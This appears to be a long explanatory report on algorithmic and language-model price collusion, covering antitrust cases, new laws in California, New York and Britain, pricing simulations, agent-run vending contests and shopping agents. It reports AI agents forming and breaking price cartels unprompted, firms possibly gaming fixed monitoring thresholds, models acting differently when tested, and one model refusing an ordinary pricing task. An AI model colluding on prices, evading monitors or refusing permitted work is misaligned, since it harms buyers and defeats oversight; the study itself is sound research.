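Landlords and hotels were both free to reject the advice, so that freedom does not explain the different outcomes. Cendyn advertised that its customers accepted 90% of recommendations, and the court did not regard that as a restraint. But the court said that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow non-binding advice.

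*Gibson* is a narrow precedent. The court ruled on the guests' allegations before trial and did not decide whether the software had raised prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, so the ruling binds only federal courts in the western states. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, notes that lower courts have reached different results. The government's case against RealPage did not produce a ruling after trial either, because RealPage settled.

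### New rules in California, New York and Britain

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers any pricing method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data, public or confidential. The law forbids anyone to use or supply such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that rule out independent decisions. Hotels that chose the same software separately and remained free to ignore its recommendations would probably still comply.

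New York's law, enacted in October 2025, covers only rented homes but is stricter. It forbids landlords to set rents with software that collects information from two or more owners or managers, analyses it and recommends rents or lease terms. It also forbids vendors to supply software for that purpose. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses such software breaks the law even without a separate agreement with a rival, and there is no exception for software that uses public data. The law therefore comes closest to banning shared rent-setting software itself, even when it helps landlords fill empty flats by cutting rents.

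Britain relies on its existing competition law. *AI and collusion*, published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, warns that rivals can exchange information illegally through an algorithm provider. A business may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. The provider can be liable too. The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without proving an agreement, which may help where software keeps prices high without one.

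### When one provider's agents resemble a cartel

Suppose forty people in a town sell used bicycles through agents from one AI company. If each agent uses only public listings and its own seller's private information, the sellers are in much the same position as the Las Vegas hotels. They chose the same adviser independently, and under *Gibson* that is lawful even if prices rise.

This would change if the company pooled its users' private information. Each seller has probably told her agent the lowest price she would accept. If the company used those figures to advise everyone, an agent might learn that most rivals would not go below $150 and hold out for $149 when its user would have taken $120. The seller would never see the other figures, just as RealPage's landlords did not need to see one another's leases. The arrangement would look even more like an agreement if the company advertised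 that its sellers did not undercut one another, and people signed up because they expected the others to comply.

*Gibson* expressly left open whether handing binding pricing decisions to a third party restrains trade. Personal agents also raise this question, because an agent with authority to sell can commit its user to a price, and the user may learn that price only after the sale.

Sellers who did not know that the provider was pooling users' private figures would be poor targets for punishment. In Britain, the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to "undertakings", which broadly means people and organisations engaged in business. Someone selling one old bicycle probably would not qualify, though someone who lets a room every weekend might. The provider knows and controls more than the sellers do, so the most useful rule would bar it from using one user's private figures to advise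 another.

The RealPage settlement offers a model for such a rule, but its 12-month delay reflects the usual length of a lease and might be unnecessarily long for bicycles. Separating the data also wouldn't stop agents from coordinating in other ways. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) argues that language models could coordinate without shared data. Its evidence is weak, because two firms in a ten-round simulation came to specialise in different products, which can happen without collusion.

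### When buyers' agents push prices down

American law also forbids buyers' cartels. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners could not agree on what they would pay beet growers. The law protects sellers as well as consumers, so buyers cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it lowered prices.

Buyers' agents that jointly hold prices down cause the same kind of economic harm as a sellers' cartel. Suppose spare rooms in a town let for $60 a night, and agents acting for nearly all visitors jointly refuse to pay more than $40. A host whose costs are $50 a night stops letting, and a visitor who would have paid $60 goes without the room. At least $10 of value is lost each night.

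But buyers can often act together lawfully. The *Gibson* opinion cites an earlier Supreme Court case about a joint buying cooperative that expelled a member. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal and asked whether the cooperative had market power. A small group whose agents place one large order for a discount resembles such a cooperative. If the agents agree on a maximum price and then buy separately, they look more like the sugar refiners. In Britain, the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to "undertakings", which generally don't include households buying for themselves, so it would not normally cover them.

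Joint bargaining by buyers can restore sales that a seller's market power had prevented. If a buyers' group negotiated the £80 bicycle in the first section down to £60, the customer who had gone without would buy it and the shop would still cover its costs. Such a group could do harm if it faced many small hosts who had no choice but to deal with it.

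## Language models that set prices and bid

RealPage built its software to recommend rents, but someone selling a bicycle can ask a general-purpose language model for a price. The model can start pricing without the long trial and error that cast doubt on the Q-learning simulations, because its training text already covers pricing, competition and price wars.

Nearly all the evidence on language models as sellers comes from simulations in which a formula determines what buyers do. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, but Keppo and colleagues point out that such deployments are too new to have produced much field data. In most of the simulations, language models charged more than sellers would if they were competing, although nobody had told the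 models to collude. How much more they charged varied greatly with the model, the wording of its instructions and the rivals it faced.

### One seller, then two

Fish and colleagues reused the simulated market from the Q-learning experiments. Each unit again costs 1 to make, and in each period the first of the two sellers sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

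units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. At the competitive price of about 1.47 each seller earns 22.29 per period, and at the monopoly price of about 1.92 each earns 33.75. A seller that drops from 1.92 to 1.60 while its rival stays put raises its own profit to about 40.5 and cuts the rival's to about 17.3.

In each period, the language model receives a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 periods and its notes from the previous period. It replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The notes provide continuity because the model has no memory of its own between periods.

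The researchers first tested each of five models alone in a market, because a model that can't price well alone is of little use against a rival. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, in all three of its runs. From period 101 onwards, it captured 99% of the possible profit in 96% of periods. Claude 2.1 twice refused the task, once on the grounds that its advice might manipulate prices. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes between periods, it found the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them.

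Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 periods. They could communicate only through their prices, and the researchers did not tell them that their rival was software. The researchers instructed both agents to maximise long-run profit, and tried two versions of these instructions with 21 runs each.

The first version told the agent to explore different strategies but to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". With the second version, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, or 15% above the competitive level. With the first version, they were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level.

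The reminder about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked whether undercutting would sell more, agents with either set of instructions answered yes every time. A shopkeeper could write either set in good faith and never learn that one leads to higher prices for customers. Asking the model would not help, since GPT-4 told the researchers that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

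Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level, and the average profit was 27.19. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 under the demand formula, so their prices must have varied. The average profit is about 0.43 on the scale from the petrol station section, where 0 is competition and 1 is perfect collusion. GPT-4 had come close to 1 with the same instructions.

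### Notes about price wars

The agents' notes suggest that they may have avoided undercutting each other to prevent a price war. In the GPT-4 experiment, the notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% came from agents given the first version of the instructions, which had produced the higher prices.

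Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices by rewinding each run to an early period and replacing one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both treatments also erased the agent's other notes, but the erasure can't explain effects in opposite directions, so the sentences did influence the price. The effect was only about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars explains only part of the overcharge.

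It is less clear that a price war would have followed. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the first version of the instructions, an agent responded to a rival's cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by only about 0.01 the next period. Because prices also adjusted slowly, the response to a lasting cut would have grown over time to about a fifth of the cut. A seller that moved permanently from 1.92 to 1.60 would then face a rival at about 1.86 and earn roughly 38.4 per period, compared with 33.75 from keeping its price high.

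This calculation uses the average reaction to ordinary price changes to estimate the reaction to one large cut, which might have been much stronger. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with rewards and punishments. But the pattern also resembles a result from the Q-learning simulations, where high prices persisted even though there was a profitable way to undercut them.

In theory, sellers who care less about the future should undercut their rivals more. But when Fish and colleagues added a line to the second version of the instructions saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The line also made the agents 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes. Keppo and colleagues instead gave their agents explicit time horizons, and pairs with a short horizon charged roughly the competitive price.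 The line about early profit may have been too vague to affect prices much.

### Bidding agents

Fish and colleagues also tested bidders, which are the nearest parallel to agents that buy for people. Two GPT-4 agents competed in 300 successive auctions in which the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Both valued the item equally, so competition should have pushed the price up to that value and left neither with a profit. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often came close to this, making a profit of 0.6% of the item's value. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made 11.5% each. For an item worth £100 to both bidders, the seller would have received about £99 in the first case and £77 in the second.

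The missing £22 is a transfer from the seller to the bidders, and the item still goes to someone who values it fully. The bidders also met the same rival 300 times, whereas two people who want the same used bicycle will probably never bid against each other again. The result better fits regular buyers, such as dealers who attend the same auctions every week. Agrawal and co-authors (2025) studied language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence of similar risks.

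### Two sellers that share a model

Fish and colleagues kept their agents' messages out of the models' training data, so the agents could not influence each other that way. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses what could happen without this separation. In its theoretical model, two sellers take advice from the same language model, which its developer retrains periodically. The language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and a setting called output fidelity determines how closely its answers follow that tendency.

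A simple example, not taken from Cao and Hu, shows how sharing a model could lead to high prices. Suppose two sellers earn 50 each when both charge a high price and 20 each when both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the one charging less earns 80 and the other earns 10. When the model always gives both sellers the same advice, "high" earns 50 and "low" earns 20, so retraining on profitable advice favours high prices. When the model's advice to each seller is decided by a separate coin toss, "high" earns 30 on average and "low" earns 50, so retraining favours low prices. With these profits, "high" earns more on average than "low" when the sellers receive matching advice more than 70% of the time.

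Cao and Hu also find that below a critical level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above that level, prices can stay either competitive or collusive, depending on the model's initial tendency. Businesses usually want consistent answers from software, and this preference could push them over the threshold. Occasional low recommendations would make the high prices look less suspicious.

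Infrequent retraining is worse for buyers. A developer that retrains its model less often uses a larger batch of past sales each time, which averages out the chance runs of low prices that might otherwise have pushed the market towards competition. The range of starting points from which the outcome is uncertain shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the range. Nobody has yet observed this process in a real market.

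### Sellers that differ

Real sellers differ in their patience, their access to data and the model they use. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time, mostly with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents with equal access to data charged 22% above the competitive price. This fell to 10% when one agent had a short time horizon, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. When the two models differed in size, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

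Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, but not at first. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% above it and five charged 3% above it.

Lee put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination ran 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

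| Sellers in Lee's market | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four DeepSeek agents. Claude sellers in the same market charged more than 40% above the competitive price. Whether a fourth competitor does much to protect buyers may therefore depend on which model the sellers use.

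The GPT sellers show why profit alone is a poor measure of harm. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level in most runs, and they earned less than they would have at the competitive price. If all four charged 2.62, the demand formula implies that about 75% of buyers would buy nothing, compared with about 2% at the competitive price. The harm to buyers is mostly lost benefit rather than a transfer to the sellers, since the sellers also earned less.

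Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Averaged over all combinations, sellers in mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one seller of each kind was much better for buyers, but that result is no longer statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude were more collusive than markets with only one of the two.

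In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, ahead of the seller that raised prices. Claude came second, Gemini third and GPT fourth. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both then lowered their prices. DeepSeek sellers settled a few cents below Gemini's price and took many of its customers. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave one GPT-4 agent the first version of the instructions and its rival the second. The agent with the second version charged less and earned more.

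One seller's choice of software can raise prices for another seller's customers, as at the German petrol stations. This also complicates liability, because a rule that punished the first seller to raise its price would miss the seller that profited most.

How a seller connects a model to the market can matter as much as the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set one price per period. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 periods. When two of these agents competed against each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

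When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two set-ups, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it. A seller might well choose the second set-up anyway, because it needs far fewer calls to the model and so costs less to run. Showing agents less of their rivals' prices could therefore protect buyers, although people comparing prices themselves would still need to see them.

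### Agents that can talk

In all these experiments, the agents could signal to each other only through prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let agents write to each other in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest in which each language model runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Inc. reported that it organised what it called a "price cartel" and told one rival that it was already coordinating with another. Futurism also calls the arrangement a cartel. According to Claude World, the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Nobody had told the model to fix prices. This was an open agreement, unlike the silent coordination in the earlier experiments, and cartel law forbids such agreements between competing businesses.

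Later models did not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Twelve runs per model are too few to be sure of the difference, but the results give no reason to expect newer models to stop colluding on their own.

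The agreements also broke down. In a contest that summer, the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same series of tests and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A one-cent cut saves buyers almost nothing, so a broken agreement helps them only if it starts a price war.

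Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which cost each agent 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

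When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers of an identical product would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, but that price would be close to 10. Without the price level, this test is weaker evidence of collusion than the written agreements.

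Anthropic attributes the matching to the tendency of copies of one model to act alike. In a programming exercise, 18 of 30 agents gave their work the same name. This similarity makes it easier for sellers to settle on a common price without discussing it. It can also do harm without collusion. In another test, agents that shared a computer system flooded it with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

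### Fining agents that divide a market

The obvious remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared that with a system of public warnings and fines. They used a market in which two firms each make two products and choose how much of each to produce. The price of a product falls as the total quantity rises:

price = 100 − (total quantity) / 2

In an experiment by Lin and co-authors (2024), each of two firms could make one product at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50, and each firm had a different cheaper product. If the firms compete, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, both prices can rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. For each product, buyers lose about 444 and the firms gain 356, a net loss of about 89. The net loss is fairly small because dividing the market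 also means that the cheaper producer makes all of each product.

Lin and co-authors found that language models divided the market in this way without communicating. To deter it, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the extra profit:

p × S ≥ extra profit per round

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. The extra profit in this example is 356. The system's first fine is 35% of the firm's profit in the round, or 630. If p is one half, the expected fine is 315, slightly less than the extra profit. The second fine is 75% of the firm's profit, or 1,350, so the expected fine is 675, which is more than the extra profit.

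The researchers ran three versions of the market 90 times each. The first had no rules. The second gave both firms a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In the third, a program ran fixed statistical tests for signs of division, such as a firm concentrating on one product. A firm that failed the tests received a public warning, then rising fines, and finally a temporary exclusion from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn relief from penalties. Each firm also received a notice of its status every round.

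Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and under 6% with sanctions. The sanctions reduced average collusion in all six setups tested, three with one model and three with two. But the program had to issue at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

The written ban clearly reduced collusion in the markets with Grok-4 Fast but increased it in those with GPT-5 Mini. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. Both results may be correct, because their agents set prices instead of quantities and their instruction was worded differently. Even so, a rule that reduces collusion in one market and increases it in another gives buyers little protection.

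The result for sanctions is strong, but the researchers scored collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were, and the monitoring program tracked the same two things. Agents could learn to pass the tests while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by about 16%, but the fines account for part of that fall.

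An online marketplace could run such a system, since it sees every listing and sale. But a marketplace that charges a percentage commission would earn less when prices fell, so a regulator might have to require the system. Warnings that lead to fines also only work on sellers who come back, because someone who sells one bicycle and leaves would be gone before the first fine.

### Testing agents before they trade

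A regulator could act earlier by certifying agents, letting them set prices or place bids for people only after they pass a test in a simulated market. Unlike an auditor of a live market, the examiner would not have to estimate each seller's costs, because the examiner sets them and so knows the competitive price.

The experiments suggest that the test would have to cover many versions of the instructions, including ones that ordinary users might write, because Fish and colleagues' results show that a few words can change prices. Lee's results show that an agent should face rivals built on other models as well as copies of itself. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover how a seller deploys the model and the prompt, as well as the model and prompt themselves. A certificate for a language model alone would therefore mean little. It would have to apply to the finished product,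 and each new version would need its own test.

Certification could still fail if agents behaved better during the test than afterwards. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that language models can act differently when they infer that they are being tested. Certification would work best combined with monitoring of actual sales, which could also catch agents whose instructions users had changed.

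Critics can reasonably object that laboratory markets exaggerate the danger and that certification would burden developers for little benefit. The simulated sellers face the same few rivals hundreds of times, their costs never change and no new competitors enter. Keppo and colleagues criticize the usual experiments for using identical or nearly identical agents. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than its test agents, because they will have different backgrounds and often different developers.

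Some evidence counts against this objection. Lee's most collusive market was a mixed one, and Fish and colleagues note that their agents could not talk to each other, whereas agents in real markets might. The objection is strongest for occasional sellers. Someone selling one bicycle has no later sales to protect, so an agent acting in their interest would undercut other sellers whenever that secured the sale. But people who let a room every weekend repeatedly face the same local competitors, as the simulated sellers do. A certification scheme could start with agents that set prices for regular sellers and leave out one-off sales.

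## Shopping agents and the prices other shoppers pay

The pricing software in the last three sections mostly works for sellers. Shopping agents affect prices from the buyers' side, and they could also help people who have no agent, because a shop that cuts a price to win agents' orders usually cuts it for everyone. Whether others benefit depends mainly on whether the shop can charge agents a separate price and on how hard agents look for the lowest one. The evidence consists of economic theory, a simulation and experiments in a mock shop.

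### How shoppers who compare prices help the rest

*A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) divides shoppers into two groups to explain why shops hold sales. Informed shoppers know every price and buy from the cheapest shop. Uninformed shoppers pick a shop at random and buy there unless the price is too high. An ideal shopping agent would turn an uninformed shopper into an informed one.

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing to supply, and nobody will pay more than £10 for it. Out of 100 shoppers, 20 compare prices and the other 80 split evenly between the shops. A shop that charges £10 is sure to earn £400 from its own 40 customers. If it charges less than its rival, it also wins the 20 who compare. But even with 60 customers, it would have to charge £6.67 to earn £400, so it never charges less.

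No fixed price can last in this market. If both shops charged £9, either could charge £8.99 and win all 20 comparers. If undercutting brought the price down to £6.67, a shop would do better to return to £10. Each shop therefore varies its price unpredictably, as real shops do with sales. Let s be the share of shoppers who compare, and H(p) the chance that the rival charges more than p. Every price that a shop uses must earn as much as £10 does, so

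p × [(1 − s)/2 + s × H(p)] = 10 × (1 − s)/2.

Solving for H(p) and averaging over the prices gives the average price for people who don't compare:

10 × (1 − s)/(2s) × ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)].

The average price is £8.11 when 20% of shoppers compare prices. If agents raise that share to 60%, each shop has only 20 customers it can rely on, prices can fall as low as £2.50, and the average drops to £4.62.

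| Two shops, 100 shoppers | Average price without comparing | Average price when comparing | Shops' total takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% compare | £8.11 | £7.56 | £800 |
| 60% compare | £4.62 | £3.59 | £400 |
| 60% compare, and shops recognise them | £10 | close to £0 | £400 |

Shoppers as a group save £400 when the share who compare prices rises from 20% to 60%. About £219 of this goes to people who changed nothing: the 40 who still don't compare and the 20 who always did. This is a pecuniary externality, since everyone buys the item either way.

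The benefit to other shoppers depends on who gets an agent. If the first users already compared prices by hand, the share of shoppers who compare stays the same, and so do prices.

In a version of Varian's model where new shops open until none makes a profit, extra uninformed shoppers raise the average price that uninformed people pay but lower the price that informed people pay. The extra customers support more shops, and the lowest price tends to fall as the number of shops grows. People who use shopping agents might therefore benefit when others don't compare prices.

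### Separate prices for agents

The shops in this model would like to charge informed shoppers little and everyone else £10, but they can't tell the two groups apart. Agents could change that, because a shop that receives an order through a commerce protocol knows that software placed it. Rules that make agents identify themselves would also give shops this information. The shops would then compete for agents' orders until the price was close to cost, which is zero in this model, and charge everyone else £10.

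The shops' total takings would still be £400. Separate prices would move about £215 from the 40 people without agents to the 60 with them. Each shop would have a reason to introduce separate prices anyway, because it could keep charging £10 to the customers it can rely on while undercutting its rival for the agents' orders.

People who compare prices by hand would still give others without agents some protection. If 10 of the 40 did so, the other 30 would pay £7.66 on average. But if those 10 then got agents too, the other 30 would pay £10 again. Once shops can recognise agents, each careful shopper who gets one can raise prices for those without.

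Requiring shops to offer agents and people the same price would bring the average price for non-comparers back to £4.62, but it would raise the price for agent users to £3.59. A regulator could check compliance by having an agent and a person ask for the same item at the same time.

Equal prices would not help in every market. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) distinguishes markets where savvy consumers improve everyone's deals from markets where less savvy consumers pay for everyone's good deals. Suppose a printer costs £100 to supply, and half of its buyers also take a £40 warranty that costs the shop nothing. Competition pushes the printer's price down to £80. If agents decline the warranty and only 10% of buyers still take it, the price rises to £96. People without agents then pay £16 more for the printer, whether or not they buy the warranty.

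### What shopping agents choose

The informed shoppers in Varian's model always buy at the lowest price. To see how real agents choose, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed agents eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy a good one for a typical person. They randomized the products' positions and varied prices, ratings, reviews and badges to measure the effect of each.

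When products differed only in price, and only slightly, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. Older models did much worse, and newer models have since replaced all those tested, so such mistakes are probably rarer now.

The agents' price sensitivity is more important for other shoppers. When the products differed in other ways too, a 1% price rise reduced a product's sales by 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model. Allouah and colleagues describe this as broadly similar to human shoppers. If sales fall by e% for each 1% rise, a small seller's most profitable price is

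unit cost × e / (e − 1),

or between 1.8 and 2.7 times its cost for these agents. Agents that shop like this would put no more pressure on prices than people do. Telling them to prioritise price made them considerably more price-sensitive, so the effect on other shoppers depends partly on what users ask for.

Position also strongly influenced the agents' choices. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. For Claude and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%.

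Agents running on the same model often bought the same product, but the most common choice differed between models. Claude chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose some brands of stapler. If most customers used such agents, a shop might stop stocking those brands, and people who preferred them would lose the option. After an update, Gemini chose more often from the top row instead of the bottom row. In a real market, this would have shifted many users' orders at once.

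Sellers can exploit these preferences. When a second model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, and the other sellers lost that share. The rewriting had no clear effect in three quarters of the cases, but in one case it raised a mousepad's share by almost 22 points.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit agents

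*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which the platform and its sellers both learned to exploit such biases. Six sellers offered products at fixed prices, with better products costing more. In each round, the platform chose how much to rank products by sellers' payments instead of quality, which product to give a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an unattractive option that makes another look better. Each seller chose how much to bid for prominence and how heavily to tailor its description to the agent.

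A formula then chose a product for consumers, based mostly on position. First place added 1.30 to a product's score, whereas differences in quality and price changed it by only about 0.15. Affonso based this imbalance partly on the mock-shop experiments. The platform and sellers learned by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the petrol station section, in 100 runs of 20,000 rounds each.

Consumers' benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37.1% compared with a market where the platform ranked by quality and sellers did not manipulate. Sellers' profits fell by 21.5%, partly because they spent money competing for position. The platform gained a little, but the combined total for consumers, sellers and the platform fell by 24.6%.

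The platform caused most of the harm to consumers. When only the platform learned, consumers lost 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, consumers gained 9.6%, because better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more promotion. When sellers learned under a fixed ranking rule, consumers still gained if bids made up two thirds of the ranking score, but lost 69.2% if bids alone determined the score.

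"Collusion" is a misleading name for this. The platform and sellers did not agree on anything, the sellers ended up worse off, and prices could not rise because the simulation fixed them. Consumers lost because they got worse products. The size of the losses also depends on some generous assumptions:

- The platform earned money only from bids. When it also took 10% of each sale, as many real platforms do, the consumers' loss fell to 14.3%, and at 20% it fell to 10.0%.
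- The platform received only half of what winning sellers paid for position, and the other half went to nobody. Counting that money as somebody's income would reduce the total loss from 24.6% to about 20%.
- With an agent that had no biases, consumers lost nothing.

All shoppers in the simulation saw the same ranking. When a quarter of them had the full biases and the rest had biases half as strong, the average loss was 28.1%. If the two groups had shopped in separate markets, the weighted average would have been about 25.5%. The more biased shoppers may therefore have made the ranking worse for the others, though the average does not show who bore the extra loss.

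A rule could require platforms to give quality substantial weight in any ranking they show to agents. Developers could also shuffle the list before the model reads it, or have the model choose once from each of several orderings and compare the answers. Sellers would then gain little from buying a high position. In the simulation, position bias alone accounted for a 29.4% loss.

### Poor choices that lower prices

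An agent's mistakes can also help other people. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) studied a market with a single seller, where buyers could be persuaded to pay more than a product was worth to them. They were thinking of targeted advertising, including persuasion by AI systems, but an agent that buys against its user's interests changes demand in the same way.

In the paper's main example, scaled up here to 100 buyers, the product costs nothing to make and the buyers' valuations are spread evenly between £0 and £100. Without persuasion, the seller charges £50, sells to 50 people and earns £2,500. The pattern of persuasion that is best for buyers as a group lowers the price to about £27. At that price, the seller needs about 93 buyers to earn £2,500, but only 73 value the product at £27 or more. The other 20 must be persuaded to buy it for more than it is worth to them,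 and they lose about £10 each on average. The 73 gain from the lower price. For example, a buyer who values the product at £60 gains £33 instead of £10.

This result requires someone to steer the right 20 people into buying at exactly that price, which random mistakes would not do. A seller who controlled the steering would use it to charge about £82. Dai and Koh also found that anyone able to control what buyers learn about a product could help them just as much without distorting their choices, so there is little reason to tolerate disloyal agents for the sake of lower prices.

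Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, worked out how an algorithm should choose if its only aim is to benefit the buyer. The best algorithm refuses some good deals at high prices and accepts some poor ones at low prices, which rewards the seller for charging less. If it instead bought whenever the product was worth more than its price, the seller could charge a high price and still make many sales.

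If valuations and sellers' costs are both spread evenly between £0 and £100, their formula tells the agent to buy when

price ≤ (100 + value) / 4.

An agent following the better rule would refuse to pay more than £45 for something worth £80 to its user, but would pay up to £30 for something worth £20. If agents followed the obvious rule of buying whenever the price is no higher than the item's worth to the user, a seller with a cost of £20 would charge £60 and sell to 40% of buyers. Under the better rule, the same seller would charge £35 and sell to 60%. However, sellers with costs above £50 would then sell nothing, so some buyers would miss products they value highly.

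Every shopper in this model uses an algorithm. If most buyers used one and the seller had to charge everyone the same price, the rest would also pay £35. But each user would be tempted to abandon the rule. An agent that paid £50 for something worth £80 would gain its user £30, while one refusal among thousands would hardly affect the price. The rule would work best if a developer applied it to all its users and sellers knew this. Such a joint refusal could raise the questions about buyers' cartels discussed in the section on rent software.

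### An accurate assistant can raise prices

Accurate advice does not guarantee lower prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market with a high-, a middle- and a low-quality product. A platform offers two of them, and the third is sold elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two on the platform. An AI assistant considers all three and shows each shopper the two that suit her best. Amazon already does something similar with Shop Direct, which lists more than 100 million products from outside merchants.

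More choice for shoppers can weaken competition by leading the seller of the middle product to raise its price. Suppose 40 keen buyers would pay £30 for it and 30 thrifty ones would pay £20. Ignoring costs, the seller earns £1,400 by charging £20 and £1,200 by charging £30, so it charges £20. If the assistant then tells the thrifty buyers about the low-quality product, they will pay only £15 for the middle one, and selling to all 70 buyers would bring in just £1,050. The seller therefore raises its price to £30 and sells only to the keen buyers, which gives the seller of the high-quality product less reason to keep its own price down.

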